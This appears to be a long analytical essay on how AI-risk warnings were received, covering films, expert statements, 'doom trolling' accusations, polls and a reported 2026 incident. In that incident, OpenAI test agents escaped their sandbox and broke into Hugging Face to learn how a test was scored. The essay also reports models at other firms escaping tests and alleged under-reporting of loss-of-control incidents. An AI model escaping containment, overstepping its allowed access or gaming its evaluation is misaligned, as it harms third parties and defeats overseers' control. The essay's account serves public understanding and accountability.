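skluug is right about the films' dialogue, but viewers may remember the war better than the motive for it. When one of the Budapest students imagined the worst, he described flames and "people fighting against robots". People who expect that may not recognise a less dramatic failure, such as software that bypasses its restrictions, as the same kind of danger.

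One American law article blames the films for distorting policy. Citing social science research, it argues that stories about murderous machines encourage people to view AI negatively, and that politicians should allow for this before they adopt pauses or licensing. It also warns that a moratorium could be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements. The article is right that a frightening film isn't evidence about AI, but there can be good reasons for a policy that a film made popular. And Young and Carpenter's 2018 experiment found that reminding people of science fiction hardly changed their views on autonomous weapons.

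*The Terminator* can be used to support a race to build autonomous weapons as well as a ban on them. Reynolds (2023) describes how American defence officials have used the film to discuss military competition. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster.

### Expert warnings, 2014 to June 2026

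| Date | Warning | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| May and December 2014 | Stephen Hawking and three other scientists write that it would be a mistake to dismiss the danger as science fiction; he later tells the BBC that AI could end the human race | The general public, through news worldwide |
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Mainly readers interested in technology, including several company founders |
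| May 2017 | A survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2016, gives a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Unusually wide press coverage for an academic paper |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | The general public |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak freely; hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction | The general public and heads of government |
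| May 2024 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues publish an article on extreme risks in *Science* | Mainly scientists and officials |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress and takeover | Brief but wide media attention |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone | Book buyers and a larger news audience |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" | Mainly people who follow AI, with some general press coverage |
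| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its skill at finding software flaws | The general public and the White House |
| June 2026 | Anthropic reports that AI may come to design its own successors and that people could lose control | The general public, mostly as news of an apparent call for a pause |

Hawking's article of May 2014 began with *Transcendence*, a new film starring Johnny Depp. Scientists were therefore using fiction to draw attention to a warning about AI while asking readers not to treat the warning as fiction.

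The 2023 statement was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

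People heard these warnings but didn't look much further into them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider the 2023 statement the most successful at gaining attention, but found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. In polls, about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but when researchers asked people to list important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

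Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they measured what moves people to act, not how people would interpret a later incident.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American.

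Participants read either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

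Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was the only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

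The experiments are good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But they measured people's answers right after a few headlines, not the effect of years of warnings. Even if individuals' worry isn't fixed, legislators and research funders have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result doesn't settle what happens to political agendas and funding.

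### Is the danger a sales pitch?

OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It said that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model. Many journalists had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating to get publicity.

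OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, but it stood to gain from attention. It created a profit-making arm that March and received a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in July. It is harder to judge whether the warning was a false alarm, because GPT-2 did little harm but machine-written spam was common within a few years.

The suspicion grew when company heads signed the 2023 statement. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, thought they were saying "hold me back!" Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts the company heads with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Because AI companies talk about future dangers in public, people can dismiss their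 warnings as advertising.

The best-known version of the charge appeared in the *New York Times* on 17 June 2026. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave the name "doom trolling" to the habit of describing terrible harms from one's own product while claiming to be unable to prevent them. He compared this to Ford warning that its trucks might burst into flames but that nothing could be done. He argued that companies that believe their warnings should stop work and lobby to make others stop, and that companies that don't believe them are frightening millions of people for money. He suggested that they might want to impress investors before selling shares, attract engineers, or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

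Newport's example was Mythos. Anthropic first shared it with only a few organisations so that they could repair flaws in their software, then released a version with safeguards in June. Newport asked why Anthropic could not have added the safeguards in April. The question is fair, but the two-month delay is also consistent with a sincere attempt to give the organisations time for repairs. His wider comparison is weaker. In a PBS interview, *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that models since GPT-2 had prompted similar concerns about software flaws, but OpenAI's stated concerns about GPT-2 were mostly about deceptive text.

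In the same interview, Newport put less weight on the commercial motives. He thought the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley talk this way about AI among themselves. If he was right, the warnings are sincere, though the people giving them may still be acting wrongly.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of human extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, though that doesn't affect whether the explanation is right.

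The companies also did not invent the warning. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace (posting as worldspiritsockpuppet), who led the 2016 survey of researchers, recalls staying near San Francisco in 2009 with people who were already worried about AI. She counted about twenty such people locally. DeepMind was founded the following year, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A reader commented that companies might still be using the idea even though they had not invented it.

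A company can profit from a true warning, just as a smoke alarm maker can be right about fires. Yudkowsky and Soares make this reply in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the profits bear on how far to trust the executives but not on how the machines will behave. Listeners can give less weight to a company's word and still consider the arguments of people who gain nothing from making them, or who gave something up, as Hinton did.

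The website also notes that Sam Altman left extinction out of the concerns he listed to Congress in May 2023, which included privacy, children's safety and disinformation. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Two weeks after addressing Congress, he signed the statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

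## Was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident received as a prophecy come true or as hype?

On 17 June 2026 Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling". About three weeks later, a group of AI agents got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack it. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and the agents were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

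The public learned of the incident in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents without identifying whose they were, because the company didn't know. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as independent reports from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face had first thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

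### Did anyone notice the first announcement?

In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, Vishal Mathur wrote that "no one really cared" about the breach until OpenAI turned it into publicity. *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, a newsletter post from 22 July, makes a milder version of the claim, reporting no sign that Hugging Face's founders or main social media account had mentioned the breach for several days. The announcement also competed for attention with another company's new AI model, released the same day, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, released the day after.

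Mathur exaggerated, since three news outlets covered the breach on Monday 20 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The security site Help Net Security published *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), and on the technology site TechRadar, Fadilpašić's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026) quoted the company's own description. The OECD's international register of AI incidents also had an entry by then, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026).

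People were arguing about policy before they knew OpenAI was involved. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with a leading commercial model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed such restrictions for putting American models at a disadvantage.

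Attention grew enormously after 21 July, but not necessarily because of OpenAI's skill at publicity. Until then, the attacker could have been an ordinary criminal using somebody else's AI model. People then learned from OpenAI's announcement that a leading developer had lost control of its own models, which was much more informative about what might happen next.

The announcement also changed which earlier warning the breach resembled. Hugging Face had written on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, in which AI agents carry out a hack without human help. Security specialists knew that forecast, but no famous film is about it. Five days later, the attack instead resembled a story nearly everyone knew, in which machines escape from their makers.

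### "Skynet Day"

An Associated Press article carried by WTOP begins, "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us," referring to the director and co-writer of *The Terminator*. The article calls "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026 but doesn't name anyone who coined it. In August, Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* attributed the name to some people in the AI safety community. 22 July was the day after OpenAI's announcement and more than a week after the attack, and nothing in particular happened that day. But the name spread so quickly that an AI-generated summary in the OECD's register, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), mistakenly gives 22 July as the date of the attack.

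The incident matches the film only loosely, since Skynet starts a nuclear war to protect itself, while OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. It fits the expert argument about AI takeover better, because the agents went after something that would help them reach their goal. The Associated Press writer acknowledged that Skynet was not at hand, and doubted that Cameron had meant to warn anybody, since he reportedly got the idea from a fever dream. The article's other comparisons are to moments when something dangerous learns to do something new, such as the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door.

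These articles don't show how common such comparisons were. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes headlines from CNBC and a local ABC station that describe models breaking out or acting on their own but don't mention a film. Measuring the influence of *The Terminator* on the coverage would require counting references to it in a large sample of articles, including those with none.

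Experts' warnings, as well as Cameron's film, got credit for anticipating the incident. The Associated Press called it a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned for years of a threat to humanity. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in *Time*, described it as the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about. The Daily Beast ran the headline *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it disclosed incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

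People who had campaigned about the danger did not praise OpenAI for its honesty. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group that wants to stop the race to build such systems, says he will celebrate when the company stops putting his life at risk. *OpenAI's Lab Leak* expresses disappointment that OpenAI's July announcement did not acknowledge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and which had warned about loss of control for many years.

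The first political reactions came within days. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the news was "extremely alarming" and called for mandatory independent testing, according to The National. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. Two days is little time to write a bill, so they had probably been preparing it already. If so, the incident gave them a chance to promote a solution they had ready, much as John Kingdon's theory of agenda setting would predict.

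Other specialists asked for more information rather than offering a sweeping interpretation. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who both wanted a much fuller account. Schulman asked whether the agent in charge knew what the agents under it were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to investigate. Most of the comments about prophecy and publicity came before anyone outside the two companies could answer such questions.

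### The publicity story

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the Hindustan Times the best-known version of the sceptical view. He called the episode "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI", part of a campaign he traced back to GPT-2 in 2019. In his account, OpenAI tells people that its technology is dangerous to suggest that it is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators. He agreed that models were getting good at finding security flaws, but he expected defenders to benefit at least as much as attackers if both had similar models.

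OpenAI's announcement gave him some grounds for suspicion. It called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", an unusual way for a company to describe its own failure. Sam Altman thanked Hugging Face for "the partnership on this". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, observed that both companies came out looking great. OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face could promote the open approach to AI that its business depends on.

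Some people went further and called the attack a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, describes getting such replies after posting about the incident on Bluesky. He called the idea ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had broken into a partner's systems, and the company hadn't noticed for several days. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which might make readers wary of his judgement, but those facts don't depend on it. Hugging Face had also discovered the breach and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. It announced the breach before OpenAI did, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had staged the attack for publicity.

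It is much more plausible that OpenAI tried to make a real failure sound impressive. Newton doubted that any benefit from this could outweigh the harm of admitting that OpenAI couldn't control its models. He may be right, but a company can regret an incident and still try to get some credit from it.

Mathur thought OpenAI also wanted to encourage regulation that would hurt smaller and open-source competitors. That fits poorly with an industry letter OpenAI signed within days, which urged the government not to ban open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). The letter doesn't settle OpenAI's motives, though, because according to Newton's newsletter, the company had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

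Other companies then made similar disclosures. The Hindustan Times counted four firms whose models had escaped or acted on the internet without permission between April and August. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and two of those companies learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Meta also disclosed a breach, and both firms traced the problem to an outside testing partner that had connected the models to the internet by mistake. That four firms had the same problem suggests a real weakness in how the industry tests its models. It is less likely that OpenAI exaggerated for publicity and its rivals copied it, since a badly configured test reflects poorly on a company.

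*OpenAI's Lab Leak* describes an initial suspicion that the incident was hype. The post opens with a joke about OpenAI creating Skynet. It then makes fun of an earlier story associated with Anthropic, about a researcher on a park bench and an unexpected email from a model, and imagines readers dismissing OpenAI's version as brilliant marketing. The similarity between the two stories had made the news easier to doubt, but after looking at the details, the writer concluded that this one was "the real deal".

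### Whose fault was it?

Many of the people who accused OpenAI of marketing thought it had done something very serious. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and complained that it played the matter down. Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to break into its systems, and it turned out to be OpenAI. She would have expected a person to go to prison, but the press, she wrote, was discussing "rogue" models instead of what the company had done.

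The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also made fun of the announcement, writing that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release. He told Straight Arrow that the neglected story was that OpenAI had been "completely reckless" in weakening the models' restrictions, testing them in a badly sealed environment and then failing to watch them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to OpenAI's framing too. He said nobody would marvel at the chemical if a company announced that its potent new product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood.

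These critics agreed about who was to blame, even though they held different views on AI takeover. Gebru and Thickstun would appear to agree in a survey that asked only whether the incident was hype, although one wanted prosecutions and the other saw little cause for alarm.

| What the incident was an example of | Who or what was mainly at fault | What should follow | People who argued this |
|---|---|---|---|
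| AI escaping human control | Companies racing to build systems they can't control | Independent testing, or an end to the race | Casar, Krueger |
| A publicity campaign | OpenAI's way of telling the story | More scepticism towards AI companies | Thickstun, Mathur |
| Corporate negligence | OpenAI's decisions about testing and monitoring | Legal and public accountability | Gebru, Hutchins, Chaudhry |
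| Defenders without the right tools | Restrictions on American models | Wider access to capable models | Sacks, Hugging Face |

People often saw the incident as a reason for something they already wanted. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it proved "a point we've long believed", that safety would come from working in the open. Less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open tools for cyber defence. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that laws that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered one of the models involved, because it had never been released.

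### "Civilizations"

The reports of 26 August contained many more details, including messages that the agents had left for one another. The popular podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in what he called plain English, and his version spread widely. In it, "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started, then got wiped out" over three months, and the last took over part of OpenAI. He described agents that were giddy with excitement or died trying.

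Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of Seth's argument and agrees with it. Seth said that agents are software, which doesn't experience time or feel emotions and can't die because it was never alive. He thought the wording mattered because it drew attention away from the lax testing that let the attack happen, encouraged people to misunderstand why the agents had acted as they did, and fed demands for AI rights. He also thought the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed to greatly improve their testing.

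Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor who had read the report, thought the "civilizations" were a matter of basic file permissions. In office terms, he said, OpenAI had given thousands of copies of its models permission to write to a shared folder, and they had left text files there.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objected in July to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thought people who used them were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that a company had set. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media laboratory, suspected that OpenAI benefited from this language, because a model described as rogue can be blamed instead of the people who ran the experiment.

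The critics were right that such words can hide a company's responsibility. Writing that a civilization was "wiped out" makes readers think about the victims, when it would be more useful to ask why the staff who cleared out the files did not stop the tests. But Seth overcorrected when he wrote that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. Nobody at OpenAI had written code instructing the agents to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came out of training, and the people who trained the models did not foresee it. Newton answered a similar comment by arguing that companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them.

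It is also hard to describe the incident without words that imply purpose. Saying that the agents were looking for information about the test helps explain why they went to Hugging Face instead of a bank, whether or not they experienced anything. Claims that they were excited or sacrificed themselves add drama but don't explain anything more.

A commenter on Bluesky told Newton that the models had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton replied that if stories about rogue machines can make machines behave that way, people should worry more. If the commenter was right, fiction influenced the incident itself as well as the reaction to it. But the commenter offered no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI, and the agents had a simpler reason to look for security flaws, because that was their task in the test.

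Dramatic descriptions continued into the autumn. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), an essay of 25 October, lists several. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Wildeford saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages. A writer for *Time* warned of a watershed for human culture. Higgins blamed journalists and politicians for repeating what he considered the industry's advertising. He preferred accounts that stressed human decisions, such as one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

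Higgins rightly pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a narrow set of material to investigate, and that METR's report did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The most trusted outside account therefore dealt mostly with what the agents did, and much less with what OpenAI's managers did. That may have encouraged the focus on the agents' behaviour that Higgins disliked.

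But Higgins went too far when he wrote that the agents had been following a logical path "rather than" hacking. They had entered another company's systems without its permission. He argued that OpenAI had restricted them badly, which is a reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't mean there was no break-in. He also blamed the alarm on industry-led narratives, though some of the people he criticised had been attacking the industry for years.

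OpenAI changed its own description as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. The company later concluded that the cause was misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models had tried to solve hard tasks using methods their developers did not intend. By then it was also calling the attack a "warning shot", the phrase that safety campaigners had used for years.

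### The emails inside OpenAI

The argument about films and advertising left out a more ordinary possibility, that people at OpenAI had seen the trouble coming. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reported for Axios on 26 August that the company had missed several signs in the weeks before the attack. Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their testing environments. According to Kubin's reading of the technical report, one of OpenAI's internal servers crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and an employee found unauthorised accounts on it and wiped it. The attack on Hugging Face began a week later.

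On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed a warning to top executives months before the attack (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

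The public couldn't read these emails, so they were not a prior warning in the sense used for the other disasters. They are closer to Carlyle Michelson's unpublished drafts on reactor water levels before Three Mile Island, or to the wave heights that TEPCO engineers calculated before Fukushima. The emails reached people with the power to act and identified the weak point, though not the company that would be harmed. If the report is accurate, the incident was therefore not a failure of imagination. Acting on the emails might have delayed a product, which is expensive in a race between companies but far less so than rebuilding a city's levees.

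The evidence has limits. The reporters saw messages, but the newspaper's account of what followed comes from workers who spoke anonymously. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, though he recognised "a need to move faster". Large companies receive many safety complaints, and readers don't know how many others proved unfounded.

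Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called the news exactly the nightmare he had been warning about for three years. He had mocked talk of AI civilizations a month earlier, but this was consistent with his warnings, because his nightmare was a greedy company making a bad decision while the government did nothing. He expected lawyers to use the emails as they had used evidence against the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash.

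Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, attributed the incidents partly to very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI, where he used to work. He added that other companies were not much better, according to the fuller text of the newspaper's report, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Someone can expect AI to escape human control one day and still blame this escape on human carelessness.

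### "Entirely foreseeable"

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. His office described the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The House committee on Katrina had reached a similar conclusion about that disaster.

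Bonta also used OpenAI's warnings against it, pointing out that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Critics such as Thickstun treated such warnings as advertising, but in a lawsuit they can help show that a company knew of a danger.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, while it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean a successful attack took place, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is true, it counts against the theory that OpenAI publicises its models' misbehaviour to impress investors, because the company would have kept most of the examples to itself.

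*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Pusateri answered that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

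Later that month Altman defended the company at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he called the incident a complete mistake, rejected Bonta's description of it, and said he had moved a quarter of the company's product engineers to safety work. He also complained that people accused OpenAI of trying to capture its regulators when it talked a lot about risks, but begged it not to kill them all when it talked only about going faster. He had a fair point about how people receive warnings from AI companies. But the two employees had sent their warnings privately to his executives, and nobody has suggested that they were trying to impress investors.

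## Did public concern about AI rise after the incident?

Most Americans told pollsters in both the spring and autumn of 2026 that AI worried them. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The best before-and-after comparison shows no rise in general hostility to AI. People may have become more afraid of AI escaping human control, but no pollster seems to have measured that fear just before the announcement.

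### Opinion before the announcement

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52 per cent of respondents said in late June that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure had stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since the summer of 2023. The only large rise came before then, from 38 per cent in December 2022. ChatGPT had just been released, and the first widely reported warnings of extinction followed within months, so that rise has more than one possible cause.

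According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 per cent. Gallup did the 2026 interviews in May, so the incident can't explain the increase.

The latest baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed largely the same Americans in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's announcement about the escaped agents. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Americans had therefore become much more hostile to one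 part of the AI industry before the announcement, but no more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

Publication dates can make these results look like reactions to the incident. Semafor reported Gallup's May figures on 29 July, and Pew published its June figures in mid-September. In November, Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news article, reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. Chapman University in California had conducted that survey in April. It was the first in the series to ask specifically about AI, so AI could not have made the list before.

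*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The article appeared in mid-November, but pollsters had completed four of the five surveys before the announcement.

### Questions asked more than once

The clearest comparison of opinion before and after the announcement comes from two Quinnipiac University polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. A second release with the same main title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the figure at 53 per cent in September. The share had risen 11 points in the year before March but barely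 changed over the six months that included the incident.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large increase but not a small one. The question was also about everyday life, so somebody could be alarmed that AI agents had attacked a company without changing what they expect from the chatbot they use at work. Similarly, in surveys about *The Day After*, opinions on defence policy changed little, but people's fears changed more.

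Among people who gave an opinion in YouGov's polls for *The Economist*, 71 per cent said AI development was too fast in May (YouGov, 2026), and the same share said so on 25–27 July, days after the announcement. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) gives a lower July figure of 63 per cent because it counts all respondents. July's answers add up to only 89 per cent, while May's add up to 100, so people could probably say they were unsure in July but not in May.

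YouGov also found in July that 73 per cent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, had reported a share of about three-quarters from a poll at the start of June. If both polls used the same wording, this share didn't change much either.

The most quoted evidence of a rise comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 39 per cent of respondents in September thought AI was affecting society for the worse. In August the share had been 36 per cent. September's figure was a record for the question, which Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was the same, the margin on the difference between the two polls is just over four points, so the rise may be chance. Both polls also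 came after the announcement, so a rise between them can't be the public's first reaction to it, though it could reflect the detailed reports of 26 August or something else that happened in September. The record high also doesn't show how much lower the earlier readings were.

The table uses the pollsters' own words where they appear in quotation marks.

| Pollster | Question | Earlier result | Later result | Before and after 21 July? |
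|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good | 2025: 31% more harm | 4–11 May 2026, 3,270 adults: 39% | No, both before |
| Pew Research Center | Whether "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people excited or concerned | 9–15 June 2025: 50% more concerned | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults: 52% | No, both before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." over ten years | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults: 42% negative | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults: 39% | No, both before |
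| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults: 55% more harm | September 2026: 53% | Yes |
| YouGov | Whether AI is advancing too fast | 9–11 May 2026: 71% too fast | 25–27 July 2026, 1,559 adult citizens: 63% | Yes, but the answer options seem to differ |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's impact on society | August 2026: 36% negative | 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults: 39% | No, both after |

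Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August and was under way when the news broke. Thirty per cent said AI made them angry, up from 19 per cent in late 2024, but most of that increase could have happened before July. The researchers could learn more by comparing people who answered before 21 July with people who answered afterwards. They would have to adjust for other differences between the two groups, since early and late respondents are often unlike each other.

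### How worried people were by the autumn

Pollsters asked more directly about catastrophe in September and October. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. It has no matching earlier poll for comparison. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), from May, was about jobs and government policy.

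The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a Public First survey for Politico. Boston 25 News carried an Associated Press report on a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a survey that ABC News and the *Washington Post* commissioned from Ipsos.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
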